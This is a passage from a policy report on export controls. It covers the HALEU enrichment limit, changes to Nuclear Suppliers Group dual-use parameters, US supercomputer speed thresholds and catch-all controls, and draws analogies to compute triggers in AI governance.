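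The society objected especially to the claim that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb", which it called inflammatory and unsupported. That claim depends on whether HALEU can be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The IAEA's conversion time of 3 to 12 months for uranium below 20 percent includes time for further enrichment, so if HALEU can be used as it is, most of that time isn't needed. The public evidence doesn't settle whether it can, and much of the evidence that would settle it is secret.

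Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also found the case unconvincing, but they agreed that the limit was open to question. They wanted a risk-benefit appraisal to find a limit that kept useful applications possible and the risk acceptable. They thought a lower limit would have a "real and meaningful" effect on nuclear technology, whereas Kemp and colleagues had expected only modest economic consequences for many designs. This disagreement about cost matters as much as the one about weapons, because even someone who thinks HALEU is hard to misuse might accept a 12 percent limit if it cost little.

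The government answered in January 2025 through Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US weapons laboratories and also works on non-proliferation. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, she said that the risk depended on the type of reactor and on the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel. She neither defended nor rejected the 20 percent line, and said that NNSA was finalising plans for a National Academies study. Her account of the risk is close to what the AEC believed in 1954, when quantity still counted. It is probably more accurate than any single percentage, but it would be much harder to write into a treaty.

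A lower line would also give inspectors more work. If the IAEA moved its own boundary to 10 percent and kept the 25-kilogram figure, a reactor with five tonnes of 19.75 percent fuel would go from 13 SQs to about 40. Unless the IAEA also changed its timeliness goals, inspectors would have to check the fresh fuel monthly instead of yearly.

### More protection, same line

Part of the nuclear industry opposed even the study, according to Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*. No report from the study seems to have been published so far. Lyman (2025) continued to argue for stricter protection in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, which considers how much HALEU should count as Category I.

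In June 2026 the US regulator proposed a partial answer, a rule that would tighten the 1979 security requirements for Category II material (NRC, 2026). After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered extra security measures for fuel plants with Category I and Category III material. It developed none specifically for Category II because the only licensees with that much material were research and other non-power reactors, which it handled through individual letters. HALEU fuel plants would hold Category II material, which these measures do not specifically address.

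Under the proposal, licensees would have to provide "prompt" detection of theft, instead of the "early" detection now required, and delay anyone trying to steal material in bulk. Existing licensees could keep their current arrangements. The NRC would keep the 20 percent line and leave HALEU in Category II, so the proposal would not impose the prevention standard that Kemp and colleagues wanted.

Lyman's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, attacked most of the proposal, which would also loosen security at nuclear power stations. But its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) called the HALEU provision a "bright spot". The organisation has no wish to flatter the NRC, so its praise is fairly good evidence that the provision would strengthen security.

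Meanwhile, the government has continued to fund HALEU production. The Department of Energy awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build HALEU capacity, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. NNSA's non-proliferation office dilutes surplus HEU into HALEU for industry and helps companies design safeguards into their reactors, according to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026).

Kemp and colleagues had called the review urgent because companies needed to know the limit before they settled their designs. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the US government was on its third round of HALEU allocations and had promised fuel for an Air Force microreactor and a nuclear-powered mission to Mars. Each design that depends on 19.75 percent fuel makes the limit harder to lower, whatever a later study finds.

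## Dual-use parameters overtaken by commercial technology

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq that had used unlisted machine tools and other industrial goods to make trigger-list items. Some of the machine tools came from Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned British company, and the British government had licensed the exports.

The NSG responded with its dual-use list of 1992. Twenty-seven governments adopted the text in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1992). According to VERTIC, the list had about 65 items, ranging from high-strength aluminium to high-speed cameras.

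An exporter needs a licence for anything on this list. Before granting one, the government should find out what the buyer will use the goods for and where, and get a promise that they won't go into a nuclear explosive or an uninspected nuclear plant. Inspectors don't follow the goods afterwards, although they would follow a reactor. The NSG's members also agreed to tell one another when they refused a licence, and to consult the government that had refused before approving the sale themselves. In 1978, before this agreement, Britain had to approach other suppliers one by one about inverters.

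### "Significant" and "controllable"

The NSG writes, in a description of itself that the IAEA circulated in 2026, that dual-use entries cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable", but it defines neither word. A significant item is presumably one that could make what the guidelines call a "major contribution" to a weapons programme or an uninspected plant. An item seems controllable if officials can recognise it, few companies outside the group make it, and legitimate sales are few enough to license.

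The drafters could set a threshold very low where there was little ordinary trade. Iraq had tried to enrich uranium with electromagnetic separators, a method other countries had long abandoned. The 1992 list covers any such machine with a total beam current of 50 milliamperes or more. According to a note to the entry, a single source of that size makes less than 3 grams of HEU a year. At that rate, one significant quantity would take more than 8,000 years.

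Widespread civilian use can make an item harder to control without making it less significant for proliferation. A lathe accurate enough to make centrifuge parts in 1992 is still accurate enough today, but far more factories may now own one.

### What happened to the values

The latest edition of the NSG's list, INFCIRC/254/Rev.13/Part 2, came out on 21 April 2026 and includes decisions from 2023 to 2025 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The table compares the original values with those in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019). None of the changes that the group has explained for 2023 and 2025 affects these entries, so the 2019 values are probably still current.

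| Item | 1992 | 2019 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling and turning machines | Accuracy better than 6 µm | Same | Value kept, exemptions added |
| Grinding machines | Accuracy better than 4 µm | Same | Value kept |
| Frequency changers | 600–2,000 Hz, control better than 0.1%, distortion below 10% | 600 Hz or more, control better than 0.2% | Widened |
| Carbon fibre | Specific modulus of 12.7 million m, or specific strength of 235,000 m | Same | Value kept |
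| Maraging steel (a very strong alloy) | Strength of 2,050 MPa | 1,950 MPa | Widened |
| Pressure gauges | Better than 1% accuracy up to 13 kPa, in any of several metals | Similar accuracy, different materials | Redefined |
| Digital oscilloscopes | More than 1 billion samples a second | No entry | Removed |

The NSG did not relax any of the main values in the table to keep up with commercial products, except for oscilloscopes. It broadened its controls on frequency changers and maraging steel.

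Oscilloscopes, which record fast electrical signals, became too widely available to control. The 1992 dual-use list included them under nuclear testing equipment. Instruments that sample faster than the old limit now sell to hobbyists for a few hundred dollars, so a government that still licensed them would spend most of its time reviewing sales to schools and repair shops.

### Machine tools

Makers of aircraft engines, moulds and medical implants want machines that can position a cutting tool to within a few micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre), so builders have steadily made them more accurate. The NSG kept its limits of 6 and 4 µm but reduced the burden of its controls by exempting some machines. By 2019 the exemptions covered machines that can make only gears, crankshafts, cutting tools or extruder screws, some lathes for small parts, and long milling machines with an accuracy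 worse than 30 µm on their main axis.

The 1992 list also covered the electronic units that control the machines. It included even units with two to four coordinated axes if they could take a part's design directly from a computer drawing. That function became routine, and the 2019 list has no entry for control units. For machine control, it covers only software that can coordinate five or more axes.

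Controls on machine tools work only if the main suppliers take part. The NSG had grown to 48 governments by 2019, and its new members included China and South Korea, which both build machine tools. Taiwan, another large exporter, is still not a member. A 2009 US Commerce Department assessment found that companies in both China and Taiwan were making five-axis machines. Taiwan has strict controls despite being outside the group, so production there doesn't prove that anyone can buy the machines freely.

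### Measuring a machine's accuracy

A limit of 6 µm means little unless everyone measures it the same way. In the usual test, a technician sends one axis of the machine to a series of positions several times and records where it stops. The results contain systematic error, such as the axis always stopping 2 µm too far along, and scatter, which varies from one attempt to the next. "Positioning accuracy" combines the two, while "repeatability" measures only the scatter.

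The NSG uses the 1988 edition of an international standard, ISO 230/2. That edition allows for three standard deviations of scatter on each side, and the 1997 edition allows for two. If *S* is the spread of the systematic errors along an axis and *s* is the standard deviation, assumed to be the same everywhere, then:

$$A_{1988} = S + 6s \qquad\qquad A_{1997} = S + 4s$$

A milling machine with *S* = 3 µm and *s* = 0.7 µm has an accuracy of 7.2 µm under the 1988 edition and 5.8 µm under the 1997 edition. The NSG's limit is 6 µm, so the machine would be controlled only under the 1997 edition. Adopting that edition without changing the limit would therefore have tightened the control. The NSG was still using the 1988 edition in 2019, which keeps the limit stable but means that builders have to test to a standard that their other customers have stopped using.

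The Wassenaar Arrangement, a separate group of governments that controls conventional arms and dual-use goods, rewrote its machine-tool entry around repeatability in the mid-2010s. The argument for this is that software can correct a systematic error, because it is the same every time, but cannot correct scatter in advance. A machine with poor accuracy and little scatter might therefore be better than its stated accuracy implies. The NSG deals with part of this problem by requiring builders to run the test with any correction software they will export with the machine.

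The NSG also lets a builder state one accuracy for a whole model, if the national authorities accept it. The builder measures five machines and averages the results for each axis. Suppose five milling machines have accuracies of 5.4, 5.8, 6.2, 6.6 and 7.0 µm on one axis. The average is 6.2 µm, so the accuracy limit of 6 µm doesn't cover the model, even though two of the five machines are more accurate than that. For models this close to the limit, the builder has to confirm the figure every 18 months. Testing every machine would be more exact, but each test requires 12 hours at a steady temperature before the measurements start.

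Governments have repeatedly revised the machine-tool entry. They "clarified and amended" it in the IAEA's *Communications of 30 November 1995 Received from Certain Member States* (1996) and changed the milling and grinding entries in an IAEA circular (2006).

### Frequency changers

The lower limit of 600 hertz goes back to the British export order of 1978, which followed Pakistan's purchases from Emerson. Since then, frequency changers have become a standard way to run electric motors efficiently, and suppliers sell them under names such as "variable speed drives". Nevertheless, by 2019 the NSG had widened the entry by dropping the upper limit of 2,000 hertz and the condition on distortion, and by including devices with less precise frequency control.

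It added rules to exclude ordinary trade. A frequency changer inside a machine tool or a vehicle is covered only if it would still meet the values after being removed and is a principal element of what is being sold. The government decides whether a particular model qualifies, "taking into account hardware and software constraints".

Manufacturers have used software limits to keep their drives below the controlled frequency. Danfoss, a Danish company, says in its manuals that it limits the output of its drives to 590 hertz because of export controls. Customers lose very little, since most motors run far below that, and Danfoss avoids applying for thousands of licences. Somebody could remove the limit, so the NSG also controls any software or key specially designed to raise an unlisted frequency changer to the listed performance.

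Buyers can also find suppliers outside the group. In 2010 the security company Symantec analysed Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant, and found that it looked for frequency changers from two manufacturers, one in Finland and one in Iran. British officials had already noted in 1978 that Pakistan could probably have copies made locally.

### Carbon fibre

The carbon-fibre entry uses two properties, and a fibre needs only one of them. Specific strength is the length of fibre that could hang freely before breaking under its own weight, and the limit is 235 kilometres. Specific modulus is stiffness divided by weight per unit of volume. Toray's T300, an ordinary grade that the Japanese company has sold since 1971, has a stiffness of about 230 billion newtons per square metre and a density of about 1,760 kilograms per cubic metre:

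$$\frac{230 \times 10^{9}}{1{,}760 \times 9.81} \approx 13.3 \times 10^{6}\ \text{m}$$

A common grade of commercial carbon fibre was already above the specific modulus limit of 12.7 million metres in 1992, so commercial fibre didn't overtake the limit later. But the volume of trade has grown. World demand rose from several thousand tonnes a year around 1990 to more than 100,000 now, much of it for wind turbines and aircraft. Formosa Plastics makes carbon fibre in Taiwan, which is outside the NSG.

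The group kept the values anyway, and added tapes and yarns that already contain resin. It also controls finished carbon-fibre tubes, but for ten years their diameter limit did not match the one on the trigger list. In its 2010–2013 review of both lists, the NSG raised the largest centrifuge diameter on the trigger list from 400 to 650 millimetres. The dual-use entry for tubes stayed at 400 until 2023, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023). In 2019, therefore, that entry did not cover a 500-millimetre tube, although a machine for winding one could be on the dual-use list. The 2023 amendment ended the mismatch and excluded tubes with walls thicker than 12 millimetres, which probably removed many ordinary engineering tubes from control.

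Governments then have to amend national law. Britain planned to update its entry for these tubes in spring 2025, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025). The same notice announced new technical parameters for chips suited to AI training.

### Pressure gauges

Enrichment plants and computer chip factories both need gauges that can measure low pressures in a corrosive gas, and chip factories have become a far larger market. In 1992 the NSG listed gauges with sensing elements of nickel, aluminium, stainless steel or phosphor bronze. By 2019 it had dropped stainless steel and phosphor bronze and added aluminium oxide and certain plastics. Stainless steel is very common in industrial gauges, so removing it must have freed many exporters from the control. New conditions on the seals narrowed the entry further.

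The NSG also rewrote the accuracy test. The old limit was an error of 1 percent of full scale, which is 130 pascals on a gauge that reads up to 13 kilopascals. The new text also covers gauges with a wider range if their error at 13 kilopascals is below 130 pascals. A gauge that reads up to 100 kilopascals with an accuracy of 0.1 percent of full scale has an error of 100 pascals, so it meets this condition.

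Even a well-drafted entry works only if licence applications are honest. In 2013 Qiang Hu, a sales manager at the Shanghai subsidiary of MKS Instruments, pleaded guilty in the United States to a scheme that used fraudulently obtained licences to export thousands of the company's pressure gauges. Some MKS gauges reached Iran's enrichment programme. Such orders looked normal because the chip industry has a legitimate need for the gauges.

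### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of aluminium tubes through intermediaries, and Jordanian authorities intercepted a shipment. The NSG's list covers tubes more than 75 millimetres across made of aluminium alloys that can reach a strength of 460 megapascals. Iraq's tubes were 81 millimetres across and made of a stronger aircraft alloy, so they met both thresholds.

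This had a legal consequence for Iraq that it would not have had for other buyers, because UN restrictions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose. The UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992) contains a July 1992 letter from the head of the IAEA about the annexes to the plan for monitoring Iraq, which cites his inspectors' experience and the suppliers' new dual-use list. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, confirmed the import ban in January 2003.

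The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, and the US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 treated them as important evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. CIA analysts pointed to the strong alloy, the unusually tight tolerances and the secrecy of the purchase. The Department of Energy's centrifuge experts and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as the bodies of an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq had been making since the 1980s.

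In September 2002, David Albright, a physicist who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, a nuclear proliferation research group, publicly questioned the CIA's view that the tubes were for centrifuges. In March 2003, after examining documents and visiting the rocket factory, the IAEA reported that they probably were not. Iraqi engineers had adjusted the tolerances over the years to try to improve the rocket. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks after the IAEA's report. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that the rocket programme best explained the tubes. The US Senate's intelligence committee reached a similar conclusion that year.

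The mistake is easier to see with some simple probability. Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{centrifuges} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{rockets} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{centrifuges})}{P(\text{rockets})} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{centrifuges})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{rockets})}$$

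A rocket maker who wants 81-millimetre tubes of a strong alloy will always meet the parameter, and a centrifuge maker may well meet it too. Since a centrifuge maker is no more likely to meet it than a rocket maker, meeting the parameter gives no reason to prefer centrifuges as the explanation. An exact match with the rocket's dimensions, however, favours rockets. If a centrifuge maker had, say, a 1 in 20 chance of ordering those dimensions and a rocket maker was certain to, someone who began with even odds should end at 20 to 1 for rockets.

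Because the tubes met the parameter, an official could tell, without knowing their purpose, that they needed scrutiny and that Iraq had broken an import rule. The NSG left the strength and diameter thresholds unchanged, which was reasonable because the entry had correctly flagged an order that needed investigation. A compute trigger could likewise flag a large data centre, but inspectors would still have to find out what its owner was training.

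### Raising a value or keeping it

When civilian products exceed a listed value, governments can raise the value and stop reviewing some of the goods that matter, or keep it and license a growing amount of harmless trade. Suppose, for illustration, that a licensing office can investigate 500 orders a year, chosen at random. If 1,000 orders exceed the value and five of them are for a secret weapons programme, each of the five has a 1 in 2 chance of being investigated. If growth in ordinary trade brings the total to 20,000 orders, that chance falls to 1 in 40. Raising the value until only 1,000 orders exceed it would restore the 1 in 2 chance for illicit orders above the new value, but the office would no longer see any below it.

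In practice, officials can approve known customers quickly and concentrate on unfamiliar ones, which makes it easier to keep an old limit. This may be why the NSG could leave its carbon-fibre limits unchanged while the market grew so much. Exporters still face paperwork and delays, though, which are probably hardest on small companies.

American machine-tool builders complained for years, through the Association for Manufacturing Technology, that they lost Chinese orders to European rivals whose governments granted licences more readily. Their complaint was mainly about uneven licensing, and raising the parameter's value would resolve it only for machines that no longer needed a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group shares some of industry's aims. In its presentation to the 2026 NPT review conference, it listed among its goals allowing as much legitimate trade as possible and reducing the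 licensing burden. It held workshops with company representatives in 2019 and 2024.

Governments add to the problem by adopting updates at different times. A single rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use exports, put into law changes that the NSG had agreed in 2005, 2009, 2012 and 2013. Until a government adopts a change, its exporters may face a different control threshold from their competitors.

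Non-proliferation analysts tend to worry more about goods that fall below the listed values. In the early 2010s, the UN panel that monitored sanctions on Iran reported that Iran was seeking items just under those values. Lowering the values would catch some of these orders, but it would also cover more ordinary trade, and buyers could switch to goods just below the new values. A licensing officer needs a rule based on the buyer's intended use to stop an order for goods below the listed values.

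## Computer speed limits set to slow nuclear weapons design

In 1992 the United States required a licence to export any computer faster than 195 million operations a second. By 2002, its limit for China and Russia was almost a thousand times as high. The NSG, by contrast, left most of its 1992 dual-use values unchanged for decades.

Limits on computer speed are the closest precedent for a compute trigger. Officials set them in operations per second, and one purpose was to keep supercomputers out of nuclear weapons programmes, which use these machines to simulate explosions.

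The United States needed other suppliers to cooperate, so in 1984 it agreed with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, to coordinate sales to third countries. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes this as the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputers for non-proliferation. CoCom, a Western committee that restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, could block a member's sale, but it dissolved in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, leaves each licensing decision to the exporting government.

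### Which weapons programmes gain from speed

A June 1998 US Energy Department study, summarised in GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), found that the value of a fast computer depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the country had good data from nuclear tests. China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned testing. Russia would gain less because it had so much test experience. A country new to nuclear weapons could probably make only simple ones, for which personal computers were adequate.

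If the study was right, speed limits could slow the improvement of existing arsenals but do little to stop a country from building its first bomb. The study came two and a half years after the government relaxed the limits. In a companion report, GAO noted that nuclear weapons were the only military use of computers for which officials had worked out what particular countries could do at particular speeds.

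### What MTOPS measured

From 1991 the Commerce Department rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An engineer worked out how many operations each processor could complete in a second if nothing held it up, weighted them, and combined the processors by a set formula. The weight depended on word length, the number of binary digits (bits) in each number:

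$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{\text{word length}}{96}$$

An operation on 64-bit numbers counted as 1, and an operation on 8-bit numbers as about 0.42. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II, a common processor in 1998, was rated at 408 MTOPS, enough to have counted as a supercomputer six years earlier.

MTOPS, like FLOP/s, measures speed, but only theoretical speed. According to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), the rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast data moved between the processor and memory. Experts who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

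Short numbers caused another problem. By the late 1990s, cheap processors could split a 64-bit unit into eight 8-bit pieces and work on all eight at once to process sound and video. Under the formula, this counted as 3.3 operations instead of one, although the splitting didn't help a physics simulation that needed 64-bit numbers.

### Ten years of increases

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2 included South Korea and most of Latin America, and Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, faced a near-embargo.

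The figures below come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, GAO, and notices by the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security). The notices include *Computers* (1994) and the *Revisions to License Exception CTP* of March 2000 and October 2000. Most of the dates are announcement dates.

| Date | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195, before the tiers existed | 195 |
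| February 1994 | 1,500, before the tiers existed | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None (merged with Tier 1) | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers in Tier 3 was lower, at 2,000 MTOPS from 1996 and 6,500 from early 2000. The government dropped the distinction in August 2000.

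The doubling time is the period divided by the number of doublings. For civilian buyers in Tier 3 between January 1996 and January 2002:

$$\frac{72\ \text{months}}{\log_2(190{,}000/7{,}000)} = \frac{72}{4.76} \approx 15\ \text{months}$$

Starting from the 1992 limit of 195 MTOPS gives a doubling time of about 12 months, but that compares a limit for all countries with a limit for one tier. The pace was also uneven. The limit did not double between January 1996 and July 1999, then doubled about every eight months until January 2002.

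### Why officials kept raising the limit

Officials based the 1996 increase mainly on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already "uncontrollable" worldwide and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would become so by 1997. The researchers assumed that a model became uncontrollable after two years on the open market, partly because manufacturers lose track of machines once the first owners replace them.

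GAO found no data or analysis behind that conclusion. Its own survey suggested that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Most of the competition abroad was between subsidiaries of American companies, and Japan and Germany had similar controls.

GAO and the Commerce Department were partly arguing about different things. GAO asked whether a buyer could get an equivalent machine from another country. Commerce called this an outdated Cold War concept and asked whether anyone could track the machines at all, including American ones. The US arms control agency added that American exports of computers and parts helped create the foreign availability that officials then cited. All three points could be true, in which case each increase in the speed limit made the next one easier to justify.

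By 2000, officials were basing the limit on manufacturers' plans. The fastest mass-market processor that August was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Companies expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so the government set the Tier 3 limit at 28,000 MTOPS.

In January 2002 it based the limit on a bigger machine, a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated at about 190,000 MTOPS. Per processor, that is less than twice the speed of the eight-processor machine, so most of the increase from 28,000 to 190,000 came from treating a larger machine as ordinary. GAO reviewed the decision later that year and called it "analytically weak". It had surveyed ten companies and found only one, Unisys, with a 32-processor Itanium system, according to the trade publication IT World Canada.

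The law required the president to tell Congress about all significant military uses of computers up to a new limit. GAO counted 172 such uses in a government-sponsored study from 1998, but the president's report for the August 2000 increase covered only 22. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the increase had just freed for civilian buyers.

### Clusters

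A licence requirement for fast machines does not stop a buyer from linking slow ones. By May 1999 engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the limit then in force for civilian buyers in Tier 3. On paper, about twenty of the fastest ordinary processors of August 2000 would add up to that. (Real performance would have been lower, because the machines spend time exchanging results.)

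India already had a cluster at a scientific research centre in Bangalore. The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that networking added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers, and that clusters performed up to a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. It warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building it, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer maker's software did automatically. Livermore thought this would matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap. Some problems also could not be split into parts for separate machines to solve at the same time. Only about 300 of the computers built for those problems were sold worldwide each year, so governments could still hope to track them.

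An AI treaty that limited the speed of each chip or server would leave the same gap unless it also counted the machines that one owner had linked together.

GAO collected ideas for a better measure from government and industry experts, who saw problems with most of them:

- Counting processors was simple, but engineers did not agree on what a processor was.
- Benchmark tests measured real performance, but results changed with the operating system, and designers could build machines to get around the test.
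- A limit tied to the list of the world's 500 fastest computers would rise automatically with technology. Its supporters liked that the list used a public, testable benchmark.
- Rating a machine by the most processors it could hold would catch buyers who planned to upgrade it, but not those who linked several machines.

In 2001, two outside panels also wanted to abandon MTOPS. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought controls on software were more reliable. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that no technical measure would work and that the government should end dual-use controls on these computers. President Clinton had said much the same that January, but he kept the limits because a 1997 law required them.

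### Notices and checks under the 1998 act

Under the 1996 rules, exporters decided for themselves whether a Tier 3 buyer was civilian. Soon American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military institute without licences. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty over the Russian sales and was fined $8.5 million.

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country without a licence. The sale then needed a licence if the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department, or at first the arms control agency, objected within ten days. Officials also had to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after its delivery to a Tier 3 country, whether or not the export was licensed.

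GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) gives results for roughly the first year. Exporters sent 938 notices, and agencies objected to 101. Of the licence applications that followed, the government approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Nine of the 101 objections concerned buyers who had already received fast computers without a licence. GAO took these nine as evidence that the notices worked, while Commerce pointed out that they were a small share of earlier unlicensed exports. Some exporters instead sold the customer a machine just below 2,000 MTOPS.

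The visits achieved less. Officials checked 104 of the 390 computers that exporters shipped to Tier 3 in the first year. They checked about half of the machines outside China but only 1 of the 191 in China. China did not allow visits until June 1998, and most later shipments lacked a Chinese certificate that the two governments' agreement required.

All 104 completed checks were favourable, but an unfinished one had found that two computers might have gone to a military user. A favourable result mainly meant that the computer was where it should be. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that a computer's use was easy to conceal and that inspectors had no special training to detect it. Doing so would have required experts and access to the machine's internal data, which would have been costly and intrusive.

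The fixed number also went out of date quickly. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were backlogged, including some of computers no longer fast enough to be controlled. Congress had by then let the threshold for checks rise with the one for notices, and by 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security required reports after delivery only above 190,000 MTOPS. In 2006 the bureau discovered an exemption for computers up to 500 MTOPS that it had overlooked through several threshold increases, and it noted that no controlled computer was still that slow.

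### Weighted teraflops

In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed to replace MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the change into effect in the United States in April 2006. APP counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second, and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, or by 0.3 for other processors. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

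A vector supercomputer with a peak of 2 trillion operations a second therefore has an APP of 1.8 WT, while an ordinary cluster with the same peak has 0.6. The new limit was 0.75 WT, so only the vector machine needed a licence. The bureau chose the weights as a rough approximation of how the two types performed on real problems. It also wanted to concentrate on specialised machines that few companies made, having accepted that Chinese institutions could already build fast clusters. (AI training mostly uses shorter numbers, which APP ignores, so the later limits on AI chips count operations differently.)

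The new unit was better, but the choice of 0.75 was hard to check. Defense Department officials conceded in GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that they had not adequately documented how they reached it. Of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed since 2002 with extensive conditions, 28 could now go to countries such as China without a licence. The department argued that analysing every military use was impractical, and that many exported machines would be obsolete within three to six years. GAO replied that a computer the US government no longer needed might still be useful to another country's military.

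Further increases followed, including ones that officials reported to Congress in 2011 (Visual Compliance, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*) and in 2016 (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016). The limit rose from 29 to 70 WT on 14 March 2023, and 70 WT appears to be the current value. For a non-vector machine, that is a peak of about 233 trillion 64-bit operations a second. From 2006 to 2023 the limit doubled about every two and a half years, much more slowly than in the MTOPS period.

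The 2023 increase was again a response to faster commercial computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that 32-processor business servers were close to the old limit of 29 WT and would probably exceed it with the latest chips. The bureau expected the higher limit to leave the number of licence applications unchanged.

### Time bought and trade lost

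Supporters of the limits could argue that the target countries were far behind in computing. In 1998 an Energy Department official told GAO that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and observers put Russia three to ten years behind the West. American officials rated China's and India's domestically built computers at 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS. A 7,000 MTOPS limit on imports must have made some difference to these countries.

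After clusters spread, the limits caused much less delay. Between May 1999 and January 2001, a Tier 3 country could build a faster computer than it could import without a licence. Any delay after that came mainly from problems that clusters handled badly and from the work of keeping them running.

The industry argued that lost sales left less money for research and so reduced the American lead. But its direct losses seem to have been modest. Companies applied for 459 licences in fiscal year 1995 and 125 in 1997. By 2006 the bureau expected the new limit to cut applications by 90 percent, or six fewer in six months. China bought only about 3 percent of American computer exports in 2004. Foreign rivals would also have struggled to take many sales while Japan and Germany kept similar controls.

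The limits probably slowed weapons design in the early and middle 1990s, when a supercomputer was a single machine from one of a few companies. By 1999 the broad limit on ordinary multi-processor machines had little effect, and a narrow control on the 300 or so specialised computers sold each year might have kept most of the benefit. No one knows how many months any weapons programme lost. In 1998 GAO asked the Defense Department to assess what countries of concern could do with computers at each speed, and in 2006 GAO reported that nobody had implemented the recommendation.

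## Catch-all controls on goods outside the list

In the late 1970s British officials suspected that inverters ordered by Pakistan would end up in an enrichment plant, but they had no legal way to stop the sale because at first no control list covered inverters. A catch-all control lets officials block such a sale by requiring a licence for unlisted goods, including those just below a listed parameter, if the buyer may want them for a prohibited purpose.

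Suppose a company receives an order for motor drives that run at up to 590 hertz, slightly below the 600 hertz at which the NSG's list entry starts.

1. The company checks the list and finds that it doesn't cover the drives. For most orders the matter ends there.
2. It considers what it knows about the buyer and the intended use, and whether the government has contacted it about either.
3. If any of this points to a weapons programme, it holds the shipment and applies for a licence. (In the EU, a company that knows of such a use reports it, and the authorities decide whether a licence is needed.)
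4. Officials compare the order with their own intelligence and approve or refuse it.

A company that ships the drives anyway may face prosecution, although it can sell the same model to a bakery without asking anyone.

### Knowing, suspecting and being told

Countries differ over what has to happen in the second step. There are three usual standards:

- The exporter knows about the prohibited use, for example because the delivery address is a weapons laboratory.
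- The exporter has grounds to suspect it. Perhaps the "bakery" has no website and wants 500 drives.
- The government has informed the exporter. This works even if the order looks entirely normal, provided that officials know something the company doesn't.

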